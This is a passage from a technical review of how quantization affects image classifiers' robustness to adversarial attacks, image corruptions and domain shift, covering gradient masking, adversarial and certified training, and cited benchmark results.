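The tests for masking cast the most doubt on the benchmark's results under PGD alone. Under PGD at ε = 0.5, the 4-bit LSQ version of MobileNetV2 had an accuracy of 38.84%, compared with 8.80% in full precision. This 30-point advantage shrank to 5 points under the complete set of attacks. Part of the decline was inevitable, since the full-precision network was already near zero and could not fall much further. But the ranking of the methods also changed. On ResNet18 at 2 bits, LSQ beat DoReFa by 33.01% to 26.61% under PGD but lost to it by 3.73% to 5.55% in the worst case. Xiao and colleagues noticed that LSQ did relatively well under FGSM and PGD but was more vulnerable to AutoAttack. PGD evidently missed many inputs that fool the LSQ networks.

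The worst-case results are more reliable. AutoAttack includes a gradient-free attack and a loss based on differences between logits, so it should work even when the softmax is saturated. Multi-step attacks were more effective than one-step attacks throughout, and larger budgets brought accuracy almost to zero. Bernhard and colleagues also found the straight-through estimator adequate at the benchmark's bit-widths, and the benchmark's dataset is the one on which Gupta and Ajanthan saw no masking, even in binary networks.

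AutoAttack can still miss adversarial examples. On a binary ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, accuracy was 6.3% under AutoAttack's automatic version of PGD and 21.5% under Square Attack, but 0.03% under the temperature-scaled attack. An error of about six points would erase nearly all of RobustMQ's 4-bit gains except those for ResNet50. Gradient masking is probably milder at 4 bits on ImageNet than in this binary network, but the benchmark's attacks do not include temperature scaling, which could test this with little compute.

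The small gains at 8 bits seem to come from the training method rather than from lower precision. Rounding at 8 bits is very fine, and QAT raised ResNet50's clean accuracy from 76.63% to between 77.01% and 77.54%, so the extra training had an effect of its own. The 8-bit versions also differed more from one another (6.21% for PACT against 3.48% for LSQ) than the LSQ version did from the original. Confirming this would require testing a full-precision network given the same additional training.

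Networks of 4 bits or fewer probably have a real but small advantage against very small perturbations, which fits the way rounding erases very small changes to activations. The advantage does not provide useful protection, and the same networks did worse than the originals on corrupted images.

*TriQDef*, a 2025 study by Guesmi and colleagues, claims a much larger benefit. Under 20 steps of PGD with ε = 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1, an ordinary full-precision network kept 3.21% accuracy, a PTQ version 8.32% and a QAT version 52.64%. Bernhard and colleagues found about 6% accuracy at 2 and 4 bits under a very similar attack. The QAT figure probably reflects gradient masking and should not be taken as real robustness until a gradient-free or temperature-scaled attack confirms it. *TriQDef* also attributes the apparent strength of quantized networks against pixel attacks to masked gradients.

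### Equal accuracy, different answers

An 8-bit QAT network can closely match the full-precision network's accuracy and still classify many images differently. In *A Tale of Two Models*, Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022) counted the ImageNet images that one version classified correctly and the other incorrectly.

| Network | Original accuracy (%) | 8-bit QAT accuracy (%) | Only the original correct | Only the QAT version correct | Share of images that differ (%) |
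|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 72.1 | 70.1 | 1,510 | 925 | 8.1 |
| MobileNet | 69.1 | 67.4 | 1,199 | 677 | 6.3 |
| DenseNet121 | 73.5 | 71.0 | 1,567 | 816 | 7.9 |

The counts imply a test set of about 30,000 images. ResNet50 classified a net 585 fewer images correctly, which accounts for the two-point fall in accuracy, but more than four times as many images changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The two versions disagreed on even more images than this, because the table leaves out those that both got wrong in different ways. As with gradient similarity, some of this disagreement would also occur between two full-precision training runs.

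Hao and colleagues then built an attack that exploits the difference by searching for a perturbation that raises the quantized network's loss while keeping the original's loss low. With full access to both networks, the attack made the quantized one fail and left the original correct in 92.3% to 97% of cases. An attacker with access only to the quantized network could train a full-precision imitation of the original and succeed in 71.1% to 96.2% of cases. An attacker without access to either network's weights succeeded in 30.3% to 77.2% of cases.

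This matters because developers often use the original network to check and debug the versions on users' devices. That check would miss an image that fools only the quantized version. Avoiding detection barely weakened the attack, which was at most 3.6% less effective than ordinary PGD against the quantized network.

The experiment also shows that attackers can still use the gradients of a network trained with 8-bit QAT. Ordinary PGD attacks on the quantized ResNet50 often fooled the original network too, whereas Bernhard and colleagues found weak transfer. Their networks used at most 4 bits, while the quantized ResNet50 used 8 and stayed close to the original.

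### What a sound evaluation must include

A claim that quantization improves or preserves adversarial robustness needs evidence from attacks on the quantized network. Attacks made on the full-precision network are not enough, because they transfer unreliably at low precision and an attacker can target only the quantized one. The attack should keep the real rounding in the forward pass and use a substitute for it only in the backward pass. No single substitute is right for every network, so it helps to try several, including one that lets gradients through clipped activations.

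The minimum set of attacks follows from the failures above:

- A multi-step attack with many steps and random restarts. Restarts alone lowered the binary VGG-16 by almost 19 points.
- A loss based on logits, or temperature scaling, to rule out a saturated softmax.
- A gradient-free attack that changes many pixels at once, such as SPSA or Square Attack. ZOO's tiny single-pixel steps make it unsuitable for rounded activations.
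- A patch attack, if the network will process images from places where an attacker could put up a sticker or a sign.

An image should count as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack that has the same kind of limit on changes to the image. Every network in the comparison, including the full-precision one, should be tested with the same attacks, because otherwise the most thoroughly attacked network will look the weakest.

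Researchers should also report accuracy over a range of ε. The range should start low enough that the full-precision network still classifies a fair share of images correctly, since two networks with near-zero accuracy cannot be compared. It should extend until accuracy reaches zero, because an attack that never reduces accuracy to zero is not working properly. The comparison needs the retrained full-precision control, preferably over several runs.

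## What happens when a robust network is retrained for low precision

An ordinary network has almost no robustness at ε = 8/255, so quantization cannot reduce it much. A fair test of whether QAT preserves robustness has to start from a robust network, usually one produced by adversarial training. Li and colleagues quantized such a network in several ways and found that whether it stayed robust depended on the images used for retraining, and hardly at all on the number of bits.

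### Retraining on clean images

They started with a ResNet20 that correctly classified 77.06% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 46.43% under PGD at ε = 8/255. They rounded its weights and activations to the same bit-width, using either PTQ or 60 epochs of QAT with PACT. The PTQ quantizer places more grid values where most of the numbers lie. The QAT runs used either clean or attacked images. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack.

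| Clean / attacked accuracy (%) | PTQ, no retraining | Retraining on clean images | Retraining on attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 76.16 / 47.84 | 88.95 / 0.10 | 76.18 / 48.48 |
| 6 bits | 76.95 / 47.74 | 90.28 / 0.13 | 77.62 / 47.57 |
| 8 bits | 76.95 / 46.58 | 90.48 / 0.03 | 77.41 / 47.36 |
| 32 bits | 77.06 / 46.43 | 90.93 / 0.00 | 77.46 / 46.34 |

The retrained networks in the 32-bit row are controls, trained the same way but without rounding or the STE. In that row, retraining on clean images alone removed all of the robustness. The 4-bit network in the PTQ column was still robust when it was quantized, and it lost no robustness. At 2 bits, none of the three methods produced a working network from this starting point.

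A developer who measured only clean accuracy would miss the collapse and think that QAT had gone very well, because clean accuracy rose by almost 12 points at 4 bits. The gain and the collapse probably have the same cause. The loss on clean images does not penalize sensitivity to small perturbations, so training can exploit patterns that predict the class well but that an attacker can easily alter. Fine-tuning can weaken the safety training of language models in a similar way.

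By contrast, 8-bit QAT on clean data left the EEG decoders in *AERIAL* about as vulnerable as before. Those decoders had not been adversarially trained, so they had no robustness from such training to lose. Gradient masking does not seem to explain the result, because the QAT version's accuracy was 22.70% under attacks built on the full-precision decoder and 22.52% under attacks built on the QAT version itself. The gradients of the two versions also had a cosine similarity of 0.998.

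After PTQ, Li and colleagues' networks lost clean accuracy as the bit-width fell, but their accuracy under attack rose slightly, from 46.43% to 47.84%, although the paper says that both accuracy and robustness decline. QAT on attacked images shows the same pattern, with the 4-bit network 2.14 points ahead of its 32-bit control. Rounding may remove a little of the perturbation, as it did when Sridhar and colleagues added it to robust classifiers. PGD may also work slightly less well through 4-bit quantizers.

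The paper does not establish whether 4-bit QAT on attacked images improved robustness, because it tests these networks only with PGD and reports one figure per setting. With 10,000 test images, each figure has a sampling error of about half a point, not counting variation between training runs. It is safe to conclude only that this training preserved the robustness of one small network.

### Adversarial training through the quantizers

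Adversarial training looks for weights that do well on the worst perturbation of each image. For a quantized network, the problem is

min over W of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L( f_Q(x + δ; W), y ) ]

where f_Q is the network with rounded weights and activations, and W are the latent weights. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's. Neither has an exact solution in practice, so the program alternates between them. For each batch of images, it does the following.

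1. It rounds the latent weights, which stay fixed while it searches for an attack.
2. It runs PGD, repeating x ← Proj( x + a · sign(g_x) ), where a is the size of one attack step, g_x is the gradient of the loss at the pixels, and Proj brings the image back within ε of the original. To get g_x, the program uses the STE at every activation quantizer.
3. It computes the loss on the attacked images and the gradient for the latent weights, using the STE at the activation quantizers and also at the weight quantizers.
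4. It updates the latent weights.

Adversarial QAT therefore uses the STE twice, once to update the weights and once to search for attacks. A poor estimate in the weight update makes training slower or less accurate, which usually shows in the results on clean images. In the attack search, a poor estimate makes the attacked images too easy, so training can lower the loss by making the gradients less useful instead of making the network more robust. A test with the same estimator would miss this, so a network trained with adversarial QAT needs to be tested with an attack that works differently from the one used in training.

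An attack needs no STE when only the network's weights are quantized. This matters for another experiment, in which Li and colleagues trained networks from scratch on clean images, quantized either the weights or the activations, and attacked with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 1/255. Reducing activations from full precision to 2 bits raised accuracy under attack by 33.47 percentage points, while doing the same to the weights raised it by only 7.31.

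This fits with rounded activations erasing small perturbations, but the 33-point gain is also the figure gradient masking is more likely to inflate. Neither kind of quantization gave useful protection at ε = 8/255.

### Starting without a robust network

Adversarial QAT can also build robustness that the starting network lacks. Li and colleagues ran it for 200 epochs from random weights and for 60 epochs from a network trained only on clean images.

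| Clean / attacked accuracy (%) | Random start | Ordinary start |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 72.17 / 45.83 | 64.95 / 50.29 |
| 6 bits | 74.04 / 46.48 | 67.51 / 37.14 |
| 8 bits | 74.41 / 46.79 | 67.23 / 36.89 |
| 32 bits | 76.30 / 46.83 | 70.65 / 41.25 |

When trained from random weights, the 4-bit network was within one point of its 32-bit control in accuracy under attack, but four points less accurate on clean images. The ordinary start did worse in nearly every comparison. It also did worse at 32 bits, so quantization cannot fully explain the gap, and its much shorter training may explain part of it.

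The 4-bit network from the ordinary start is very odd. It has the lowest clean accuracy in the paper and the highest accuracy under attack. It kept 77% of its clean accuracy under PGD, while the other networks in its column kept 55% to 58%. Li and colleagues conclude that, from an ordinary start, fewer bits give more robustness, but this depends entirely on the 4-bit result. Without it, the column would suggest the opposite, because the 6-bit and 8-bit networks scored about four points below their control.

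The 50.29% figure could come from a misprint, an unusual training run or a masked gradient. Masking at 4 bits would be a little surprising, since the 4-bit networks from the other two starting points show nothing like it, but a gradient-free attack could quickly check for it. The figure should not count as evidence for either side until someone repeats the run.

### The cost, and a cheaper way to transfer robustness

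Adversarial QAT is slow. With seven-step PGD, each batch needs seven backward passes to generate the attack and one more to update the weights, while ordinary QAT needs only one in total. Li and colleagues describe this as a sevenfold overhead on top of QAT, which already takes far more compute than PTQ.

Their less compute-intensive alternative adapts a method that Vaishnavi and colleagues published in 2022. An adversarially trained full-precision network acts as the teacher, and the quantized network is the student. The student learns to match the teacher's internal representations while learning the classification task. Training the student requires no attacked images, so it avoids the computation needed to search for them, but the teacher still has to be trained adversarially. The table gives the student's accuracy under attack, again at ε = 8/255.

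| Student's starting weights | 4 bits | 6 bits | 8 bits | 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 45.10 | 48.50 | 48.16 | 47.87 |
| Random | 34.58 | 35.66 | 34.75 | 40.66 |
| Ordinary | 19.40 | 18.71 | 18.52 | 31.64 |

When it started from a robust network, the method preserved nearly all of the robustness and needed very little data. Trained on 1% of the training set, or about 500 images, the 6-bit student reached 76.45% accuracy on clean images and 47.93% under attack. The shortage of data hurt the 4-bit student more, and it reached 66.89% and 43.42%. A developer who already has a robust network can therefore quantize it to 6 or 8 bits with little effort, though on this evidence PTQ does about as well with even less.

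Quantization clearly did harm from the other two starting points. The quantized students scored 5 to 6 points below the 32-bit control when training started from random weights, and 12 to 13 points below it when training started from an ordinary network. These are the paper's largest losses that retraining alone cannot explain. Coarse rounding is an unlikely cause, since the 8-bit students lost about as much as the 4-bit ones even though their grid was sixteen times finer. Something else about the quantized training must be responsible, perhaps the clipping of activations or settings that suited the full-precision students better. Quantized training can evidently make robustness harder to learn even at precisions where rounding has little effect on a finished network.

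### Why earlier work found larger losses

Some earlier research found that quantization hurts adversarially trained networks more than ordinary ones. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* rounded weights to 3 bits without retraining. On CIFAR-10, a robust wide ResNet's accuracy fell from 87.27% to 19.84% on clean images and from 66.8% to 17.9% under PGD, while an ordinary network's clean accuracy fell from 95.00% to 47.92%. The gap was larger on MNIST, where the robust network's accuracy fell from 98.40% to 42.69% and the ordinary one's fell by only 0.2 points.

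The quantized CIFAR-10 network lost only two points to the attack because it barely worked even before the attack, so this result conflicts less with Li and colleagues' PTQ result than it appears to. The network tolerated rounding poorly, which the paper traces partly to the last layer. Rounding changed the robust network's weights there enough to give the error matrix a Lipschitz constant above 2, higher than in the other networks it tested.

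The procedures also differ. Li and colleagues used at least 4 bits and a grid that follows the distribution of the values, while the earlier study used 3 bits and an evenly spaced grid in every layer. A follow-up, *Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness* (Song, Ranjan and Li, 2021), shows how much the grid matters. It tested the same robust network with logarithmic grids, whose values are closer together near zero, and with a bit-width chosen separately for each layer.

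| Robust wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy (%) | Under white-box PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 87.3 | 46.8 |
| 3 bits, evenly spaced | 19.8 | 17.7 |
| 3 bits, logarithmic | 33.9 | 28.5 |
| 2 to 4 bits by layer, logarithmic | 81.8 | 48.6 |

The layer-wise version restored all of the accuracy under attack and most of the clean accuracy, still without retraining and without using more bits. It averaged about 2.8 bits per layer, with 2 bits in nine of the 32 layers, 3 in twenty and 4 in three. The three 4-bit layers were the first, the second and the last, so a few sensitive layers seem to have caused most of the collapse.

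Song, Ranjan and Li choose the settings by starting each layer at 1 bit and adding bits until the rounded weights pass two tests. The Lipschitz constant of the rounded weights may exceed that of the original weights by at most 10%, and the Lipschitz constant of the rounding error must stay below a limit. They try both kinds of grid and keep the one with the smaller error. They set the limits by trial and error, but the procedure takes little compute because it never runs an attack.

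The 2020 paper may still conflict with Li and colleagues on QAT. It reports that combining QAT with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone, and suggests that the two have poorly aligned goals. It omits the figures for lack of space, so readers cannot tell how large the loss was or whether clean accuracy also collapsed. Li and colleagues' results show that the goals can be compatible at 4 bits and above.

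### Evidence from other networks

Guesmi and colleagues also compared QAT and PTQ as ways to produce a low-precision robust network. With adversarial training, accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.03 was 74.53% in full precision, 68.6% after QAT and 62.85% after PTQ. QAT did better than PTQ, but the gaps were nearly the same on clean images (78.25%, 71.83% and 65.29%). The attack was also probably too weak to test robustness well. It lowered each network's accuracy by less than four points, whereas one of nearly the same size lowered the accuracy of Li and colleagues' robust network by about 30 points.

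Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024) at the University of Copenhagen came closest to a replication on larger models in *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*. They used Wide ResNets and vision transformers on six image datasets, up to TinyImageNet (200 classes). They quantized the networks to 8 bits with PTQ and then fine-tuned them on either clean images or attacked ones, again with ε = 8/255.

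Thorsteinsson and colleagues' preliminary tests, on a small convolutional network and a ResNet-18, were consistent with Li and colleagues' findings about clean data. Ordinary fine-tuning of a compressed robust network restored clean accuracy but greatly reduced robustness, while adversarial fine-tuning improved robustness. In the larger experiments, they report that adversarial fine-tuning could make compressed networks about as robust as uncompressed ones trained adversarially from the start. It needed only a few epochs, so the computation required for each epoch is less of a burden.

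The two studies found different effects from PTQ alone. In the Copenhagen tests, both clean and robust accuracy dropped significantly before fine-tuning, whereas Li and colleagues saw almost no change. The choice of quantizer could explain the difference, given how much it mattered for Song, Ranjan and Li.

The evaluation is stronger than Li and colleagues' in one respect, because it uses two attacks from AutoAttack, one of them with a logit-based loss. Both attacks still rely on gradients, but gradient masking is less of a concern at 8 bits. The study cannot replace a test of 4-bit QAT on a large robust network with a matched full-precision control.

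### Training for a proof of robustness

All of these figures come from attacks, which can only find failures. A verifier can instead prove that no perturbation within ε changes the network's prediction for a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists. Unlike accuracy under attack, it is a lower bound on robustness.

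One way to get a proof is interval bound propagation, which Gowal and colleagues developed for full-precision networks. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, adapted it to low precision. Instead of one image, the program sends an interval for each pixel through the network, from x − ε to x + ε. In each layer, it writes every incoming interval as a midpoint μ and a radius r, and computes

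centre = Σ w_j μ_j + b

radius = Σ |w_j| r_j

The layer's output must lie between centre − radius and centre + radius. The program then scales both bounds, rounds them down to integers and clips them to the allowed range, exactly as the quantized network does with ordinary values.

For example, a neuron might have weights 2 and −1 and no bias, with its first input between 3 and 5 and its second between 1 and 3. The input midpoints are 4 and 2 and both radii are 1, so the output has midpoint 6 and radius 3 and lies between 3 and 9. If the network divides by 4 before rounding down, the bounds become 0.75 and 2.25, which round to 0 and 2. No perturbation within the input ranges can produce a value outside that interval.

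This works because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. The jumps that defeat a Lipschitz bound only widen the interval here. A robustness proof needs the lower bound for the correct class to be higher than the upper bound for every other class. Where it is not, the training loss adds up the shortfall,

L = Σ over wrong classes i of max( 0, upper_i − lower_correct )

and the program uses the STE to send its gradient back through the rounded bounds to the latent weights. This is QAT with intervals in place of activations.

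The bounds are often too loose, because they are computed as if all of a layer's inputs could take their worst values at once. So after training, Lechner and colleagues run a more thorough verifier. If the bounds fail to prove robustness, it searches for an attack with PGD. If that also fails, it splits the widest input interval in half and repeats the process on both parts. A quantized network has only finitely many possible inputs, so the search must eventually end in a proof or a successful attack, but it was limited to 20 seconds per image.

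With 8-bit weights and activations, certified accuracy at ε = 4 on the pixel scale was 95.6% on MNIST and 59.8% on Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. The best earlier certified accuracies for quantized networks were 53% and 36%, respectively. Clean accuracy was 99.2% on MNIST and 86.3% on Fashion-MNIST. Nearly all of the improvement came from training, since splitting the intervals reduced the share of undecided MNIST images only from 3.51% to 3.47%.

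The method failed on CIFAR-10. Depending on how strongly training penalised large weights, the network had either 83.1% clean accuracy and no certified robustness, or 30.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at ε = 4. Lechner and colleagues found that many interval bounds were clipped at the ends of the quantization range even where the ordinary activations were not. A clipped bound has a gradient of zero, so training could not improve it. They suggest quantization ranges that adapt to the intervals as well as to the activations. A learnable clipping limit like PACT's would be a natural starting point.

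### Why a floating-point certificate does not carry over

A certificate is a proof about one function, and quantization changes that function. Suppose a verifier proves that the correct class's score exceeds every other by at least 0.1 for all images within ε. If quantization can shift each class score by up to 0.06, the lead could shrink by 0.12 and the answer could change. The original proof does not limit the shift, which may be larger elsewhere within ε than on the clean images where it is measured. Bounding it over the whole region would amount to certifying the quantized network. Lechner and colleagues point out that Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner showed in 2020 that verified networks can become vulnerable after quantization.

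In *Compression Aware Certified Training*, Xu and Singh (2025) measured how much certified accuracy is lost in a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. They compared three training methods: SABR, a leading certified training method that ignores compression; QA-IBP, their reproduction of Lechner and colleagues' method; and CACTUS, their own method.

| Certified accuracy (%) | Unquantized | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integers |
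|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 35.13 | 12.11 | 1.12 |
| QA-IBP | 22.53 | not tested | 20.75 |
| CACTUS | 32.65 | 31.89 | 28.81 |

SABR had the highest certified accuracy before quantization and almost none afterwards, although its clean accuracy fell only from 52.38% to 42.18%. CACTUS kept most of its certified accuracy. The comparison supports training with quantization in mind, but SABR's losses look too large to come from rounding alone. Converting a number to 16-bit floating point changes it by at most about 0.05%, unless it is extremely small or large. That should not lower certified accuracy by 23 points and clean accuracy by 7. Part of the drop may come from the conversion procedure. On TinyImageNet, with a ResNet-18 at ε = 4/255, SABR lost far less at 8 bits, falling from 18.67% to 16.45%, and CACTUS was less than a point ahead.

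CACTUS does not use the STE. During training, it searches for the most damaging change to the weights within a limit η and minimises the loss both with and without that change. Rounding moves a weight by at most half a quantization step, so if half a step is no larger than η, the search covers the rounded weights. Xu and Singh prove that the loss after rounding is then no higher than the loss at the exact worst change.

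The program only approximates the worst change, so this is not a guarantee, and the theorem does not cover rounded activations. Raising η from 0.1 to 1 reduced the loss from quantization but also lowered certified accuracy beforehand. At η = 0.1, certified accuracy fell from 36.27% before quantization to 16.72% at 8 bits, while at η = 1 it was between 15% and 17% both before and after. *ARQ* (2024) has the same goal but uses a different bit-width for each layer.

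Randomized smoothing offers another kind of certificate, but the floating-point version doesn't carry over either. The method adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the class that the network chooses most often. Lin, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Integer-arithmetic-only Certified Robustness for Quantized Neural Networks*, explain that the usual proof assumes continuous Gaussian noise, which a chip limited to integers cannot generate. A developer could store rounded noise in advance, but the proof depends on the noise distribution, which rounding changes in a way that is hard to calculate precisely.

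Their solution is noise drawn from a discrete Gaussian distribution, which takes only grid values and has an exact formula. If the network chooses class A with probability at least p_A and any other class with probability at most p_B, the answer stays the same for every change on the grid with a Euclidean length below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

where σ is the scale of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the distribution's cumulative function. With p_A = 0.9, p_B = 0.1 and noise much wider than the grid spacing, R is about 1.28σ.

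On CIFAR-10 and Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, Lin, Lou and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of floating-point smoothing, with inference four to five times faster. The speed matters because each certificate requires many passes through the network. The program estimates the two probabilities from those passes, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. The certificate also limits the total length of a perturbation, whereas Li and colleagues' attacks and Lechner and colleagues' proofs limit the change to each pixel, so their percentages can't be compared with those of Lin, Lou and colleagues.

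## Corrupted inputs and new domains

Fog, low-quality cameras and unfamiliar surroundings affect deployed networks more often than attacks do. Tests under these conditions don't use gradients to produce the inputs, so gradient masking can't distort their results as it can with attacks. Separating the effect of rounding from the effect of retraining is still just as hard.

### Accuracy on corrupted images

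Xiao and colleagues ran their 36 quantized ImageNet classifiers on ImageNet-C and averaged the accuracy over all its corruptions and severity levels. The table shows the results for ResNet50 after QAT with LSQ, which also trains the step size.

| ResNet50 | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | Relative drop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 76.63 | 40.37 | 47.32 |
| 8 bits | 77.54 | 40.06 | 48.34 |
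| 6 bits | 77.36 | 40.04 | 48.24 |
| 4 bits | 76.99 | 39.48 | 48.72 |
| 2 bits | 69.83 | 29.64 | 57.55 |

At 8 bits, the network gained 0.91 points of accuracy on clean images and lost 0.31 on corrupted ones, so in absolute terms it kept nearly all of its robustness. Its relative drop from clean to corrupted images was larger than the original's. With the same relative drop, its clean accuracy of 77.54% would have given 40.85% on corrupted images, 0.79 points more than it scored.

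The 2-bit network lost 6.8 points on clean images and 10.7 on corrupted ones. By the same calculation, its lower clean accuracy accounts for about 3.6 of the 10.7, and the other 7.1 reflect greater sensitivity to corruption. Here both measures worsened, and a developer who tested only on clean images would underestimate the loss on corrupted ones.

All 36 networks did worse than their full-precision originals on both measures, whereas 35 of them had done better under small adversarial perturbations. The losses at 8 bits were small, from 0.17 to 1.13 points. The 36 results are not independent, because networks with the same architecture share one original, but the pattern holds for all four architectures.

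Rounding alone doesn't explain the sizes of these losses very well. A 4-bit grid is about sixteen times coarser than an 8-bit grid, so rounding should cause a far larger loss between 8 and 4 bits than between full precision and 8 bits. In ResNet50 the loss between 8 and 4 bits was 0.58 points against 0.31, and in ResNet18 it was smaller, 0.75 against 1.08. Retraining probably caused a good part of the 8-bit losses, but again the benchmark lacks the control that could confirm this.

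### Which corruptions quantization makes worse

Xiao and colleagues report that impulse noise (stray black and white pixels) and glass blur harm quantized networks the most, and brightness the least. For ResNet18, however, the ranking is the same in the full-precision network. These LSQ results show that the corruptions that hurt a network most are not necessarily those for which quantization makes the most difference.

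| ResNet18 accuracy (%) | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 19.76 | 18.34 | 17.54 | 12.70 |
| Glass blur | 21.88 | 21.03 | 20.79 | 18.62 |
| Gaussian noise | 25.88 | 26.21 | 25.79 | 19.85 |
| Defocus blur | 28.34 | 25.91 | 25.01 | 20.79 |
| Low contrast | 34.32 | 31.72 | 30.65 | 25.92 |
| Pixelation | 39.59 | 37.29 | 35.99 | 30.59 |
| Brightness | 60.05 | 60.25 | 59.40 | 54.08 |

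The 8-bit network lost the most accuracy on low contrast (2.6 points), defocus blur (2.4) and pixelation (2.3), and gained slightly on Gaussian noise and brightness. These three corruptions that lowered accuracy most all weaken the differences between neighbouring parts of an image. At 2 bits, accuracy still fell by the most points on pixelation and low contrast, but the largest proportional drop was on impulse noise, at 36% of the original accuracy.

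### Small changes between frames

Accuracy does not measure how stable predictions are from frame to frame, which matters for video. Xiao and colleagues also used ImageNet-P, a set of short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame, and measured how often the predicted class changed between consecutive frames. For ResNet50 with LSQ, this flip probability rose from 0.072 in full precision to 0.079 at 8 bits, 0.111 at 4 bits and 0.207 at 2 bits.

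Quantization raised flip probability most on the sequences whose frames differ least. When only the brightness changed, ResNet18's flip probability rose from 0.039 in full precision to 0.102 at 4 bits, although its accuracy on brightened images fell by less than a percentage point. Under shot noise, which differs sharply between frames, it rose only from 0.207 to 0.212. Rounding would produce this pattern, because it erases most small changes in an activation but turns a few of them into full quantization steps.

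Changing the image-resizing software caused a loss of accuracy that looks unrelated to rounding. When the Pillow library resized the test images by copying the nearest pixel, the full-precision ResNet18 lost 1.9 points of accuracy, the 8-bit LSQ version lost 5.2 and the 2-bit version lost 6.5. Since the 8-bit network lost nearly as much as the 2-bit one, the quantized networks may have adapted to the resizing method in their retraining data. Developers can avoid the problem by using the same image software for training and deployment.

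### Domain shift on DomainNet and PACS

A new domain changes the overall style of the data rather than degrading individual images. *Quantization Meets OOD* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of QAT under this kind of shift. The paper takes a ResNet50 pretrained on unlabelled images, trains it in full precision on several domains, and then runs QAT on the same data with two methods, LSQ and EWGS. It measures in-domain accuracy on held-out images from the training domains.

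The team used PACS (9,991 images in 7 classes), OfficeHome (15,588 images of household and office objects in 65 classes) and DomainNet (586,575 images in 345 classes). Each DomainNet training run held out two of the dataset's six domains. The table gives the LSQ results, averaged over two runs.

| Dataset and precision | In-domain accuracy (%) | OOD accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, full precision | 62.04 | 40.95 |
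| DomainNet, 8 bits | 60.97 | 39.10 |
| DomainNet, 5 bits | 60.43 | 38.46 |
| DomainNet, 4 bits | 60.95 | 39.14 |
| PACS, full precision | 96.42 | 85.29 |
| PACS, 5 bits | 80.07 | 57.38 |
| PACS, 4 bits | 80.44 | 57.40 |
| PACS, 3 bits | 77.39 | 54.35 |
| OfficeHome, full precision | 78.44 | 60.31 |
| OfficeHome, 3 bits | 59.58 | 38.15 |

On DomainNet, 8-bit QAT lowered accuracy by 1.07 points in-domain and 1.85 points on new domains. The loss varied widely between the new domains. *GAQAT* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work by the same group, gives the full-precision accuracy for each domain. On photographs, accuracy fell from 57.82% to 51.22% at 8 bits, and this domain accounts for more than half of the average loss. On clip art and quick drawings, the 8-bit network did slightly better than the full-precision network.

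On PACS, 4-bit QAT reduced in-domain accuracy by 16 points and OOD accuracy by 28. Because QAT didn't preserve in-domain accuracy, this result doesn't show whether a network that recovers its accuracy also recovers its robustness. Low precision doesn't seem to have caused the drop, because 5 bits did no better than 4. With the same QAT method, Xiao and colleagues' 4-bit ResNet50 slightly outperformed its full-precision original on ImageNet, so the drop on PACS probably reflects the small dataset, the starting weights or the training settings.

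The DomainNet losses also don't consistently grow as precision falls. LSQ lost 1.85 points of OOD accuracy at 8 bits and 1.81 at 4, while EWGS lost 1.71 and 2.21. If rounding were the main cause, the 8-bit losses should have been close to zero.

The extra training, rather than quantization, could explain the lower OOD performance. The full-precision networks trained for 15,000 steps on DomainNet and 5,000 on each of the other two datasets. QAT then added 50,000 steps on DomainNet and 20,000 on each of the others, using the same source domains, and no full-precision network received those extra steps. Long training on the source domains could by itself erase general features that the network learned in pretraining. The paper concludes that quantization harms OOD performance, but its experiments show only that quantization and extra training together harm it.

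### The dispute over ImageNet pretraining

*QT-DoG*, a 2024 paper by Javed, Le and Salzmann, reached a conflicting conclusion about QAT and new domains. Jiang and colleagues trace the conflict to the starting weights. *QT-DoG* started from a ResNet50 trained on labelled ImageNet images, and Yu and colleagues argued in 2024 that such pretraining leaks information about the test domains. A network can do well on a supposedly new domain because it was already trained on similar labelled images. Jiang and colleagues therefore used weights from MoCo-v2, a method for training on unlabelled images.

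To test the explanation, they used ImageNet weights in their own setup. With LSQ at 4 bits, accuracy on the art domain of PACS rose from 51.07% to 76.51%, close to the *QT-DoG* result, without tuning the training settings. The 51.07% appears to be the better of two runs that averaged 46.25%, so the typical gain may be closer to 30 points than 25.

The swap shows that the starting weights matter a great deal, but leakage doesn't fully explain the result. The full-precision network with MoCo-v2 weights scored 84.62% on art, so it generalized well without any leaked labels. It is still unclear why 4-bit QAT ruined that network and not the ImageNet one. The ImageNet weights may be easier to retrain at low precision. Jiang and colleagues also give no full-precision score for the ImageNet version in their setup, so we can't tell how much OOD accuracy it lost to quantization.

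### Sharp and flat minima

Jiang and colleagues suspect that QAT loses OOD accuracy because it leaves the network at a sharp minimum of the loss, where a small change in the weights raises the loss considerably. At a flat minimum the same change does little. For a single weight at a minimum with curvature h, moving the weight by ρ raises the loss by about

½ · h · ρ²

The usual argument for flatness is that a new domain shifts the loss surface slightly, so the trained weights are no longer exactly at the minimum. If the minimum is flat, the loss increases only a little. At a distance of ρ = 0.05 from the minimum, the increase is 0.00125 if the curvature is 1 and 0.125 if it is 100.

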